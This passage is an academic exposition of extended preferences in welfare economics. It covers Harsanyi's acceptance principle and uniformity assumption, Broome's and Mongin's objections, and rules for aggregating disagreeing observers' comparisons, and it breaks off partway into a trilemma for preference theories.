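Ben ranks z above y and y above x. Suppose Carl imagines being Ben and puts x on top, because Carl himself would love to live under x. Carl has then learned something about his own tastes and very little about how Ben's life would go. The acceptance principle forbids this. It has two versions. Write ≽ᵢ for "is at least as good as, according to i". Then, for any states x and y, any person i and any observer j:

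- One-way version: if (x, i) ≽ᵢ (y, i), then (x, i) ≽ⱼ (y, i).
- Two-way version: (x, i) ≽ᵢ (y, i) if and only if (x, i) ≽ⱼ (y, i).

Greaves and Lederman find the one-way version in a 1977 book by Harsanyi, although other writers often credit him with the two-way version. The economist Amartya Sen stated the two-way version in 1970 and called it the identity axiom. As far as Greaves and Lederman can tell, neither man had a strong reason for his choice.

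The one-way version is weak because it allows Carl to be indifferent between two of Ben's positions when Ben clearly prefers one, so an observer who didn't care which of the six positions he occupied would satisfy it. It also lets Carl rank two positions that Ben cannot compare. The table in the first section requires the two-way version because Ben's column has to follow Ben's order.

Even the two-way version, as it stands, covers only outcomes that are certain. Carl could obey it and still put being Ben at 2 under x, 8 under y and 9 under z. But Ben finds y exactly as good as a 4/7 chance of z with x otherwise, which puts y at 6 on this scale, whereas Carl's 8 amounts to a 6/7 chance. With 8 in place of 6, the total for y rises from 11 to 13 and y overtakes x, which has 12. So an observer who means to add vNM utilities needs a further requirement: when he compares lotteries over policies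 as Ben, he must rank them as Ben does. He then takes on Ben's attitude to risk along with the rest of his tastes. (The requirement still doesn't cover a lottery between being Ana and being Ben.)

### Pork and beef

An example from Sen, retold by Mongin, shows what goes wrong without the principle. A devout Muslim and a devout Hindu are at a dinner where one of them will eat pork and the other beef. Suppose the observer describes each guest's position only by what that guest eats. Either way, the dinner contains one position of eating pork and one of eating beef, so she must count the two arrangements as equally good. Yet both guests prefer the arrangement in which the Muslim eats the beef and the Hindu eats the pork.

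If the observer counts each guest's religion as part of his position and ranks his two possible dinners as he does, she finds that both guests do better in the arrangement they both prefer, so she no longer contradicts them.

Mongin remarks that Sen was discussing a principle of the American philosopher Patrick Suppes, which requires only the outward reading of a position. On the fuller reading, the case also raises the harder question of whether it is worse to break Hindu law as a believing Hindu or Muslim law as a believing Muslim. The acceptance principle does not settle this, because it applies only when the observer compares two positions of the same person.

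### Why an observer should accept the other person's ranking

Harsanyi thought the principle of adopting the other person's tastes was simply consumer sovereignty, the doctrine that a person's interests depend on their own preferences and not on what somebody else thinks is good for them. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) calls a similar idea preference autonomy and writes that, in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

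This explains why someone with Harsanyi's view of welfare would want observers to obey the principle, but not why observers would obey it. Greaves and Lederman imagine Petra choosing between meat and fish in a restaurant. She prefers meat, and Quinn accepts that the choice is hers. He can still prefer being Petra and eating fish to being Petra and eating meat, even though being Petra includes loving meat. His preference is compatible with respecting her choices, because respecting them means not interfering with them.

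Mongin treats the principle as a stipulation rather than a logical truth. That is probably its best defence for anyone who wants an observer to advise a government. We can instruct Carl to follow Ben's ranking whenever he compares Ben's positions, and the instruction doesn't have to describe anyone's natural preferences. But this doesn't help philosophers who hope to use observers' preferences to explain what welfare is, because they have to work with the preferences that rational, informed people would have.

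In 1968, the Indian economist Prasanta Pattanaik offered an argument that might fill this gap. He thought that to experience Ben's position, Carl must transform himself through imagination into Ben, so Carl's utility from the position must be the same as Ben's. Greaves and Lederman accept that Carl needs to imagine Ben's life accurately, since otherwise his preference would be uninformed. But they deny that the conclusion follows, because two people can imagine exactly the same thing and react to it differently. Pattanaik's argument looks better if "utility" means felt satisfaction, since Carl might well learn how satisfied Ben would be by imagining Ben's life perfectly. Even if Carl knew how Ben would feel, though, he could still prefer a less satisfied life.

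### Hare's argument from knowledge

R. M. Hare made a bolder claim in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, explains it with a professor who wants to cycle to the office on a sunny day. Two students, John and Mary, are waiting for him there and would prefer him to drive. According to Hare, if the professor fully knows what John's situation is like, he must prefer that the professor drive if he were in John's place with John's tastes, and this preference must be exactly as strong as John's. Allan Gibbard named this principle Conditional Reflection.

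Hare thought the principle was true because of the meaning of "I". When the professor thinks of the person in John's place as "I", he describes that person and also already endorses what that person wants. Rabinowicz doubts this. Someone may know that if he were a sadist he would want to cause pain, without now wanting that desire to be satisfied. So the principle needs an exception for preferences that a person regards as corrupt, and Rabinowicz suggests treating it as a requirement of rationality instead of a truth about the word "I".

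Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known defence of a similar principle for beliefs. He showed that someone who violates it can end up with a set of bets that is certain to lose, provided she gives the imagined situation some chance of being real. Rabinowicz thinks this defence doesn't carry over, because the professor has no chance of occupying exactly John's position.

Suppose Hare is nevertheless right that the professor acquires preferences matching John's and Mary's. His own wish to cycle has strength +4, and the preferences he acquires against cycling have strengths −3 and −2. Hare would have him weigh these like any conflicting desires of his own, which gives −1, so he should drive. But the preferences concern three different situations. If the professor cycles today, he satisfies his own preference and frustrates neither of the acquired ones, because he isn't in John's or Mary's place.

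Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to repair the argument. A moral judgement must be the same for all three situations, so they have the professor make his preferences equal while changing them as little as possible. If he measures the change by straight-line distance, he ends up at the average, −1/3, and drives. If he adds up the sizes of the changes, the result need not be the average. Starting from +6, 0 and −3, for example, he would end up at 0 instead of +1. Rabinowicz admits that he doesn't know why the straight-line measure should be the right one. Hare also largely assumed that the strengths of different people's preferences lie on a common scale, so his argument cannot supply the unit comparisons that an observer needs.

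### Olga, Neil and the banker's life

Greaves and Lederman argue that the principle is false of ordinary rational preferences, using an example adapted from the philosopher John Broome. Olga, an academic, values intellectual achievement more than high earnings, while Neil, a banker, values high earnings more. Both are happy with their choice of career.

Imagining herself with Neil's tastes, Olga might think so little of them that she would still rather be an academic whose desire for money is frustrated than a banker who satisfies it. Neil, who has those tastes, ranks the two lives the other way round, so Olga would violate the acceptance principle. Paul, who was choosing between art school and business school, did not violate it, since he put being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes at 0 and being a contented banker at 0.3.

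Olga can accept that an academic with a banker's tastes would be frustrated, and so much worse off than one with an academic's tastes, and still rank both lives above the banker's. Greaves and Lederman see no reason why more information or more careful reasoning must change her mind if her basic values stay the same.

Some people like Olga may be expressing an ideal of how to live and not a preference about their own good. But we can't assume this of her just because Neil disagrees with her, since the question is whether his ranking should settle what is good for someone with his tastes.

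### Why a preference theory needs the principle anyway

A theory that bases welfare on preferences leads to a contradiction if observers may disagree with Ben about his own positions. Greaves and Lederman derive the contradiction from two assumptions. The first is the ordinary preference theory, on which v is better for Ana than w exactly if she prefers v for herself. The second is that one position is better than another if everybody prefers it.

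Take two new policies, v and w, and suppose that Ana and Ben each prefer v for themselves. Suppose also that everybody, Ana and Ben included, would rather be Ana under w than Ben under v, and would rather be Ben under w than Ana under v. Then:

1. (v, Ana) is better than (w, Ana), because Ana prefers it for herself.
2. (w, Ana) is better than (v, Ben), because everybody prefers it.
3. (v, Ben) is better than (w, Ben), because Ben prefers it for himself.
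4. (w, Ben) is better than (v, Ana), because everybody prefers it.

The fourth step leads back to the start, so each position is better than itself. Each person's ranking is nevertheless consistent. From best to worst, Ana's is (w, Ben), (v, Ana), (w, Ana), (v, Ben), and Ben's is (w, Ana), (v, Ben), (w, Ben), (v, Ana). The problem is that Ana ranks (w, Ben) above (v, Ben), against Ben's own preference, and Ben ranks (w, Ana) above (v, Ana), against Ana's.

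Even the one-way acceptance principle would rule out these rankings. A preference theorist could instead give up one of the two assumptions. Without the first, the theory no longer respects people's preferences about their own lives, and without the second, a position could fail to be better even though everyone preferred it, which is strange if welfare comes from preferences. Greaves and Lederman can't think of a well-motivated alternative to the acceptance principle that would block all such cases. They also insist that needing a principle is no evidence for it, and they conclude that the preference theorist faces a serious problem with or without it.

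The argument is weaker against other theories of welfare. A hedonist would rank Ben's positions by how pleasant they are for him and could accept that Ben sometimes prefers a less pleasant one.

### Which tastes to adopt

An observer who accepts the principle still has to decide which of Ben's preferences count. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch a seven o'clock train and wrongly believes he must leave home at six. Leaving at half past six would be early enough, and he would rather stay at home longer. An observer who copied his preference for leaving at six would make him worse off by his own standards.

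Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most suited to rational choice. He wants the observer to use true preferences. He thinks this respects preference autonomy, because calling a person's goal bad for them can only mean that it conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

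The correction is easy to defend in Ahmed's case, but harder when it changes someone's values. Suppose Neil would come to care more about learning than money after years of careful reflection. Preference theorists disagree about whether such a change should count. If it does, the observer takes on the tastes of an improved Neil who doesn't exist, and the actual Neil may object. Greaves and Lederman add that the relevant information can't include a claim such as "a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless", because the judgment about welfare would then come from some other theory.

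Adaptive tastes may pass Harsanyi's test. Someone who grew up with few opportunities may have learned to want only what she can get, and she may be calm and well informed about it. An observer could ask whether she would keep these tastes if she understood how she acquired them, but she might keep them even then. The acceptance principle fixes only how he compares her positions with one another, so he can follow her ranking and still place all her positions low compared with other people's, if he can give a reason.

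A person can have expensive tastes without being mistaken about anything. If Ben needs fine wine to be as satisfied as Ana is with beer, an observer may judge that he is worse off than she is on the same income. A rule that favours the worse-off would then give him more money. The view that Ben should pay for his own tastes is about responsibility, not about how well off he is.

Harsanyi makes an exception for sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which he excludes even when they are among a person's true preferences. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. Harsanyi also mentions an older proposal by the German philosopher Leonard Nelson to count only legitimate interests, but notes that Nelson gave no clear test for identifying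 them.

This exclusion can change the choice of policy. Suppose that 2 of Ana's 10 points under x come from her wish to see Ben do badly. Without them, the total for x falls from 12 to 10, and y comes first with 11. Ana may still be as well off as the table showed, because if her life goes better when she gets what she wants, it also goes better when she sees Ben do badly. Harsanyi's reason for leaving out the 2 points is a reason not to help her get them, so an observer could use 10 when judging how well off she is and 8 when ranking policies. An observer who sided with Smart would use 10 for both and put x first, even if the two observers agreed on every other number in the table.

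## Whether all observers must reach the same comparison

Suppose Carl drew up the table in the first section. A second observer, Dina, agrees with Carl's numbers for Ben but halves his numbers for Ana.

| Policy | Being Ana (Dina) | Being Ben (Dina) | Dina's total | Carl's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| y | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 11 |
| z | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

Dina has respected both people's tastes. In her table Ana still ranks x above y and y above z, and is still indifferent between y and a lottery that gives x with probability 4/9 and z otherwise. The acceptance principle permits both tables, even when we extend it to lotteries. But Carl's totals rank x first and z last, while Dina's rank z first and x last. The two observers also disagree about levels, since Carl would rather be Ana under x than Ben under z, and Dina would rather be Ben under z.

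A much smaller disagreement would have been enough to change the ranking. If Dina had multiplied Ana's numbers by 0.8, x and y would have tied at 10, and with any smaller multiplier x would no longer have come first.

The disagreement matters even to someone who doesn't want to add anything up. Broome (1993) points out in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that if Carl prefers one position and Dina the other, a preference theory implies at most that the first would be better for Carl and the second better for Dina. We still don't know whether Ana is better off than Ben. Harsanyi needs uniformity, the claim that all observers have the same extended preferences. Mongin notes that Harsanyi's formal presentation may suggest otherwise, but that his conclusion doesn't follow without this assumption.

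### The case for agreement

In his 1977 essay on morality, Harsanyi relied on what he called the similarity postulate: once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on between two people, we should assume that they would react to a situation in much the same way. He presented this as an assumption, not a psychological finding. Without an assumption like this, Carl could know everything about Ben's behaviour and still have no idea how much Ben enjoys anything.

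Harsanyi also made a more ambitious argument from the causes of preferences. If Ana and Ben want different things, something must explain the difference, such as their genes, schooling or experiences. Harsanyi writes a person's utility as V(A, R), where A is the resources available to that person and R is a complete list of these causal factors. Since R already contains everything that makes people differ, the function V depends only on the laws of psychology, and "this function must be the same for all individuals" (Harsanyi, quoted by Mongin). If he is right, Carl and Dina are both trying to estimate V, and at least one of them has made a mistake. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and should expect significant errors, especially about people from a very different culture, but he thinks the comparisons are still meaningful.

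Greaves and Lederman illustrate the argument with two people who seem to disagree about extended alternatives. One would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and the other would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi would say we have not fully described the alternatives. Once we add the upbringing that produces each taste, both people should rank the alternatives the same way.

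The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a general version of this step in a 1971 book, later translated as *Justice and Equity*. Whenever two people's preferences differ, we move whatever causes the difference into the description of what they are ranking. Once we have done this for every cause, everyone must have the same preference. Kolm called it the fundamental preference of the society's members.

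Arrow suggested for the same purpose that even the ability to enjoy wine belongs among a person's goods. In his view, each policy gives Ana one complete list of such goods and Ben another, and everybody has the same preferences among lists. Ana and Ben can still disagree about policies, because they receive different lists. To support putting all the differences between people into such lists, Arrow drew on Pascal, who argued that we love only a person's qualities, never the person. If smallpox destroyed a woman's beauty, a man who had loved her for it would stop loving her, although she would still be the same person.

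### Causes and objects of preference

Broome thinks that this whole line of argument rests on a simple error, which he first exposes in a case with only one person. Someone cares about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and cares more about comfort as she gets older. At age t, the function

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

represents her preferences. Another function represents them equally well, and we get it by dividing U by t/100:

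V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

If a life has 100 units of comfort (c) and 10 of excitement (e), then log c is 2 and log e is 1 in base 10.

| Age | Weight on comfort | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

At any given age, V is U divided by a fixed positive number, so both functions rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order. Both also describe correctly how her tastes change with age. But between 25 and 50, U goes up and V goes down. We can't infer from either change whether she likes getting older, because the two would support opposite conclusions. Comfort and excitement are objects of her preference in these formulas, whereas age is only a cause of it. Broome marks this distinction with a semicolon, writing U(c, e; t), and allows us to rescale the function by a different amount for each value of whatever follows the semicolon.

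A cause of preference can also be an object of preference. People care about their education, for example, and it shapes what they care about. Broome argues that we therefore have to list it twice, once as the education a person is thinking about and once as the education she actually had. Olga, the academic from the previous section, can think about a banker's upbringing as part of the life she is ranking, but she ranks that life with the values her own upbringing gave her. Kolm seemed to think that we escape a cause's influence by contemplating it, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

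Harsanyi's function is the same for everyone in the sense that anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences. But it contains many rankings, one for each set of causes. To compare Ana with Ben, Harsanyi has to take Ana's number from the ranking her causes produce and Ben's from the ranking his produce. These numbers are values of two different utility functions, and we can rescale either function without changing anybody's preferences. Dina did this when she halved the numbers wherever the causes were Ana's and left Ben's numbers alone. A psychology that predicted every choice Ana and Ben would ever make would fit Dina's table as well as Carl's. Broome adds that one number could be larger than the other even if everybody preferred the position with the smaller number.

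### When nothing of the observer is left

Broome finds a second argument for uniformity in Harsanyi, mixed in with the first, and believes that Arrow uses it too. If Carl took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of Carl's personality would remain, so the life would be exactly as good for him as it is for Ben. The same is true of Dina, so if being Ben under y would be better for Carl than being Ana under y, it would also be better for Dina. If we also assume that a position is better for someone exactly when that person prefers it, Carl and Dina must have the same preference.

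Broome accepts everything except the last premise, for which he considers two defences. One is that getting what we prefer is good for us *because* we prefer it. But if Carl's preference made being Ben better for Carl than being Ana, it would also make Ben better off than Ana, and Ben can hardly be better off than Ana because of what Carl prefers.

The other defence is that welfare doesn't depend on preferences, but people tend to prefer what is good for them. This is true at best of rational, well-informed people, as Arrow and Harsanyi both acknowledged. Broome doubts even this narrower claim. In cases like that of Olga and Neil, which Greaves and Lederman adapted from him, he sees no reason to think that either person is irrational or has missed some fact. Lives contain goods of different kinds, and he doubts there is a single correct rate for trading one kind against another. He suspects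 that people who find the argument convincing assume that a good life consists of one thing, such as happiness, and that each life contains a definite amount of it.

Broome is sure that we can compare people's welfare. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he therefore treats the failure of these arguments as a refutation of ordinalism, by which he means the view that all our information about welfare comes from preferences.

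### Swapping places

Mongin reaches the same conclusion as Broome by distinguishing a preference from a prediction. He adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker so that each man would rather have the other's life, including his state of mind. Both know exactly what each life is like, yet they rank the two lives in opposite ways, and Mongin sees no contradiction in this.

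A complete psychology might let everyone predict whether the banker is more satisfied with his life than the shoemaker is with his. (Mongin sets aside the problem of how to measure satisfaction.) The two men could agree on the prediction and still have opposite preferences, because someone may want a certain life even if they expect to be less satisfied in it. A psychologist might also correctly predict that Carl will prefer being Ana and Dina will prefer being Ben, but this would give Carl and Dina no reason to agree with each other.

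Kolm (1997), in a foreword to *Justice and Equity*, does find something inconsistent in such wishes. If the banker got his wish, he would have the shoemaker's preferences and would want to be the banker again. This may give the banker reason to hesitate. But people can coherently want a change they know would alter their tastes, as Paul could when choosing between art school and business school.

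Rawls objected on moral grounds. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he argued that anyone who really shared Kolm's fundamental preference would be a "bare person", ready to give up any conviction, loyalty or attachment if a different set promised more satisfaction on the common scale. Suppose Ben is devoted to his religion and his children. As a bare person, he would regard them as two of many possible sources of satisfaction, and would exchange them for Ana's attachments if hers scored higher. Rawls thought this leaves out what it is to lead a life of one's own, with particular aims that express one's character.

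A defender could answer that Carl needs to set his commitments aside only while making the comparison, much as a judge sets aside her politics in court. This answers the charge that the method requires people to live as bare persons. But uniformity is supposed to hold for the preferences people actually have, or would have if they were rational and informed. If Carl must first suspend his loyalties, we have learned only that observers agree once they set aside the commitments that made them disagree.

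Arrow had two doubts about this method. If Ben's satisfaction depends on some inner quality that Arrow lacks, then Arrow has never had the experience he would need to judge it. His guess will not match Ben's judgement, although the method requires the comparison to be the same whether Ana, Ben or a third person makes it. Second, even if he knew everything, reducing a person to a list of qualities seemed to him to deny that person's individuality. He thought that Pascal's conclusion, that we love people only for borrowed qualities, should make us pause. Arrow admitted that he couldn't express this thought well and wasn't sure that he would defend it, but he suspected that it explained why he had been so reluctant to give up the view that we cannot compare people's utilities.

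### What a defender can still say

Kolm's best reply is that the fundamental preference was about happiness, not about who would rather be whom. In his foreword he concedes that preferences about whom to be seem to depend on who has them, and that an account of what causes people's preference orderings would not tell us how satisfied anyone is. He wants to explain happiness instead, and psychologists already study how it depends on people's circumstances and characters. Carl and Dina should therefore ask whether Ana under y is happier than Ben under y, and this question has the same answer whoever asks it. Kolm thinks we can answer it at least sometimes. He compares a prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 with a surfer on Malibu beach, and says it would be insane to claim we can't tell which of them is happier.

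This seems to avoid Broome's objection, because if happiness can be compared between people, we can no longer rescale Ana's numbers separately from Ben's. But Kolm has to assume that there is a single kind of happiness to compare, and he notes that one person may be more serene and another more excited. He must also assume that happiness is what matters for policy. And he compares only levels of happiness, because he thinks any general measure of how much happier one person is than another is meaningless. He could tell Carl and Dina whether Ana under x is happier than Ben under z, but not whose totals to use. If they only wanted to help the worse-off person, the totals wouldn't matter, and y would come first in both of their tables.

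Harsanyi can make a similar reply, because he often wrote about satisfaction as if it were a feeling. Greaves and Lederman accept this as a reading of some of his work, and set it aside only because they are interested in preferences. In his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes comparing two people as asking how much satisfaction each gets from his own position, given his own attitudes. Since we don't know the psychological laws well enough to calculate this, he recommends imagining each position and putting aside our own attitudes as far as we can. He compares the observer to a historian with strong political views who tries to write fairly about the past. The historian will never be completely free of bias but can come reasonably close.

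If satisfaction is a feeling, there may well be a fact about how much of it Ana and Ben have. But earlier in the same paper Harsanyi rejects the view that welfare consists of feelings. He argues that people want real success and real love, and would not settle for a perfect illusion of them. He officially defines satisfaction as the degree to which a person's life fulfils their informed preferences. On that definition Carl and Dina still face their original problem, because nobody has explained what makes a given degree of fulfilment for Ana equal to the same degree for Ben. Harsanyi also claims less about observers here than in his earlier work, expecting only that their conclusions will be close most of the time. But a difference of just over a fifth in the size of Ana's unit is enough to change which policy comes first.

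The British economist Ken Binmore agrees with Harsanyi, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009), that rational ethics would have little or no content if nobody could compare utilities. Binmore calls extended preferences "empathetic preferences", and in his books on fairness he explains agreement about them by social evolution instead of psychological laws. People constantly have to settle who gets what, partly by imagining themselves in each other's position. They learn how to weigh one person's gain against another's by imitating people who do well. Binmore argues that in a stable society these standards will converge until nobody gains by using a different one.

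This could explain why neighbours often agree about who needs something more, even if Broome is right that reason doesn't require them to agree. Binmore has to assume that the society stays stable long enough and that its members learn from one another. He also has to accept that a standard can spread because it helps people reach agreements, whether or not it measures anyone's welfare correctly. The standard may partly reflect who had more bargaining power while it was forming. One village might settle on Carl's table and another on Dina's, with uniform empathetic preferences within each village. A government choosing a single policy for both villages would still need a way to decide between x and z.

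## What to do when observers disagree

### Letting each observer keep a ranking

The simplest response is to accept that Carl and Dina make different comparisons. Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem still applies to each separately, so each, given an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, ranks policies by average vNM utility. If a and b are the numbers for Ana and Ben in Carl's table, Carl ranks policies by (a + b)/2 and Dina by (a/2 + b)/2. Both are utilitarians, but they use different formulas, and a third observer might use another.

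This leaves very little settled about policy. Suppose we multiply Ana's column in Carl's table by some positive weight and leave Ben's column alone.

| Weight on Ana's numbers | Ranking by total |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | x, y, z |
| Between 7/9 and 0.8 | y, x, z |
| Between 0.75 and 7/9 | y, z, x |
| Below 0.75 | z, y, x |

No weight puts y last, but every other strict ranking is available.

On this approach, nobody has to give up their values, and each observer can still give consistent advice. But, as Broome pointed out, this leaves open whether Ana is better off than Ben. Roberts (1996), in *Discussion of Suzumura's Paper*, asks whether objective comparisons underlie observers' subjective ones. If they do, Carl's and Dina's tables are evidence about the same thing, and it makes sense to combine them. A preference theorist has to combine them for a different reason, because on that theory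 facts about who is better off must come from people's preferences.

### Combining the rankings

The economist Kotaro Suzumura, whose survey Roberts was discussing, asked how far extended sympathy can help us escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. When observers disagree, the theorem comes back, with positions such as (y, Ben) in place of policies. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, restate its conditions for a rule that turns the observers' rankings into a single ranking by welfare:

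- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of complete, transitive rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always complete and transitive too.
- Weak Pareto: if every observer prefers one position to another, the first ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the comparison of two positions depends only on how observers rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no observer's ranking always becomes the result.

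No rule satisfies all of these conditions. Greaves and Lederman think that some of them are too strong here. A rule needn't handle irrational rankings, and some pairs of lives may really be incomparable. Observers can also report their preferences over lotteries, which contain more information than a ranking of lives.

The extra information is useless if we keep independence, as Sen proved in 1970. Carl puts Ana under x at 10 and Ben under z at 9. Subtracting 9 from all his numbers and multiplying by 100 turns these two into 100 and 0 without changing any of his preferences. A rule that can use only two positions therefore can't distinguish a small difference from a large one, and must depend only on their order.

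Dropping the other excessive demands doesn't help either, as Greaves and Lederman show with their Spinelessness Theorem. They keep weak Pareto and independence, allow incomparable positions, and require only that strict betterness be transitive. They also assume that there is a set of positions, any four of which observers could rank in any combination of ways. The rule must treat people alike, though it may give Ana extra say about her own positions if it gives Ben the same extra say about his. Every observer then has a veto over every pair in the set, meaning that if even one person prefers the first position to the second, the second cannot come out better.

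The proof relies on a theorem by the economist John Weymark, which establishes that under the other conditions there is exactly one oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which each member has a veto. If the oligarchy included Carl but not Dina, we could swap the two and get a second oligarchy, since the rule treats people alike. But there can be only one, so it must include everyone.

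Greaves and Lederman advise giving up independence, because they know of no good argument for it in this setting. In elections, one reason to want it is that rules that violate it can reward voters for misreporting their preferences. That reason doesn't apply here, because the question is how people's preferences determine whether Ana is better off than Ben, and nobody is voting on that.

The Borda rule shows what giving up independence involves. A position gets one point for last place in an observer's ranking, two for the place above, and so on. Ben under z gets 5 points from Carl and 6 from Dina, and Ana under x gets 6 and 4, so Ben under z wins 11 to 10, even though the observers are evenly split on this pair. The two would tie without a third position, Ben under y, which Dina places between them and Carl places below both.

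The problem with the Borda rule is that someone who thinks places in a ranking measure welfare doesn't need extended preferences. They could use Ana's and Ben's own rankings and say that x is as good for her as z is for him, since each is that person's favourite. Greaves and Lederman call this approach structuralism. A version based on people's answers about lotteries sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Then y scores 4/9 for Ana and 4/7 for Ben, and its total of 1.02 narrowly beats the total of 1 for each of the others. But Kate may care far more than John about which flavour of ice cream they get, and if the flavours are the only options, this method implies that she doesn't.

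Greaves and Lederman see more promise in the Kemeny–Young rule, which selects the ranking that reverses the fewest of the observers' pairwise preferences in total. When Carl and Dina are the only observers, three rankings tie: his, hers, and a compromise that puts Ana under x between Ben under z and Ben under y. The rule also doesn't account for lotteries, so they suggest looking for a version that uses utilities, but don't offer one.

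If the observers and the combined ranking in such a version all obey expected utility theory, and the combined ranking respects unanimity, then Harsanyi's aggregation theorem implies that the combined utility is a weighted sum of the observers' utilities. A plain average of the two tables gives totals of 9.5 for x and 9.75 for both y and z. Doubling every number in Dina's table would leave her preferences unchanged, but averaging the doubled table with Carl's puts z first. To choose the weights, we would have to compare Carl's units with Dina's, which is the same kind of problem we consulted them to solve for Ana and Ben.

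### Keeping only unanimous comparisons

In 2012, Adler recommended counting one position as at least as good as another only if every observer ranks it so. The six positions form fifteen pairs. In six of these, both positions belong to the same person, and the acceptance principle guarantees agreement. The other nine compare Ana with Ben, and Carl and Dina agree about who is better off in seven of them:

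| | Ben under x | Ben under y | Ben under z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana under x | Ana | Disputed | Disputed |
| Ana under y | Ana | Ben | Ben |
| Ana under z | Ben | Ben | Ben |

They also agree about who is worst off under each policy: Ben under x, and Ana under y and z. Both observers consider Ana under y the best off of these, followed by Ben under x and then Ana under z. A rule that ranks policies only by the welfare of the worst-off person therefore gives the order y, x, z, even if the disputed pairs remain unsettled. Carl and Dina rank the policies in opposite orders by total welfare, so they agree on no part of that ranking.

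If the observers disagreed less, they would agree on part of the ranking. Suppose each observer multiplies Ana's numbers in Carl's table by a number between 0.79 and 1. They would all put z last, though some would put x first and others y. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, traces this kind of partial ranking to Sen, who asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer that question without knowing exactly how to weigh one Roman's welfare against another's.

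Pivato offers a general model of such rough comparisons. A position consists of a psychology (someone's tastes, beliefs, memories and so on) and a physical state, which includes their health and wealth. The ranking of positions must be transitive but can have gaps. It has to agree with a person's own ranking whenever the psychology stays the same. Also, for any position and any other psychology, there must be some physical state that is at least as good for the second person and another that is at least as bad. (Carl and Dina's shared ranking doesn't yet meet this condition, because no policy gives Ana a life that both of them rank as high as Ben's under z.)

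One way to get such a ranking is to appoint a jury and keep only its unanimous judgements. A two-thirds majority would not be enough, because its judgements can form a cycle. Suppose three jurors rank three people, the first in the order P, Q, R, the second Q, R, P, and the third R, P, Q. Two of the three put P above Q, two put Q above R, and two put R above P.

The gaps might mean that we can't discover whether Ana under x is better off than Ben under z, or that there is no fact to discover. Pivato compares the second possibility with relativity, in which some distant events happen neither before nor after one another. In either case, he thinks rough comparisons are enough for many decisions, such as whether to transfer wealth from the extremely rich to the very poor, or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague.

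But unanimity becomes rarer as we consult more people. Greaves and Lederman point out that a single rational, informed person who thinks education makes a life worse would prevent us from saying that more education makes a life better, other things being equal. In a medium-sized country, somebody will disagree with almost any comparison. Agreement would be even rarer if we counted every preference a rational person could have, because if one ranking is rationally permissible, its reverse presumably is too. A small jury would agree more often, but we would need some reason besides her disagreement with us to leave out the person who hates education.

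Adler can exclude some dissenters, because he counts only judgements made with good information and clear thinking. If all such observers judge that Ben is better off than Ana, he thinks this arguably guarantees that Ben is. One might object that this is circular, because it explains welfare through beliefs about welfare. Adler replies that we explain redness similarly, since a thing is red if its surface makes it look red to normal observers. This seems a fair answer, but it doesn't help when careful observers disagree. Adler also allows a sympathetic observer to overrule someone's tastes, for example by caring more about Ben's health than Ben does, so under the unanimity rule even two of Ben's own possible lives could be incomparable. For readers who reject such paternalism, Adler offers an alternative version in which everyone accepts a person's self-interested ranking of their own lives.

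### Trusting people about lives like their own

Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and John Roemer suggested in 1991 that people are experts on those who resemble them. In Pivato's version of the idea, Ana can compare her life with those of people whose minds are close to hers, because she easily empathises with them, or because she used to be like them or could become like them. For instance, people can say whether they enjoy the piano more now than they did as teenagers. If Ana can compare herself with Carl, Carl can compare himself with Dina, and Dina can compare herself with Ben, we might link their judgements to compare Ana with Ben.

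Experts must agree about any people they can both judge, but this isn't enough to make their combined judgments consistent. In an example adapted from Pivato, five people sit in a circle, and each can judge only themselves and the two people beside them. They all prefer more income. Everyone who can judge a pair of neighbours thinks the next person round the circle is better off even with one unit less. So the second person with 8 units is better off than the first with 9, the third with 7 is better off than the second with 8, and so on round to the first person again, with 4. The first person would then be better off with 4 units than with 9, although they prefer 9 and no two experts have disagreed.

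Pivato proves that chaining never contradicts people's own rankings if the local judgements are suitably consistent and we can shrink every such circle to a single person by adding or removing people one at a time. We may remove someone only if their two neighbours can judge each other directly. In the circle of five, the neighbours can't do this because their minds are too different.

This method requires much less imagination than Harsanyi's, since nobody has to understand a life very unlike their own. But it doesn't help if Carl and Dina disagree and are both similar enough to Ana and Ben to count as experts. Requiring experts to agree is the same as requiring uniformity, but within a smaller group. This requirement is natural if each expert knows part of an objective truth, but less so if they rank lives by different values, as Olga and Neil do.

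### The trilemma for preference theories

Greaves and Lederman argue in their other paper that even if we had a good rule for combining observers' rankings, extended preferences would not rescue the theory that welfare consists in satisfying one's rational, informed preferences. Their argument is a trilemma that depends on how much we require of a rational, informed person.

If we require only consistent preferences and knowledge of ordinary facts, the acceptance principle is false, as the case of Olga and Neil showed. A welfare ranking based on everyone's extended preferences may then contradict what people prefer for themselves.

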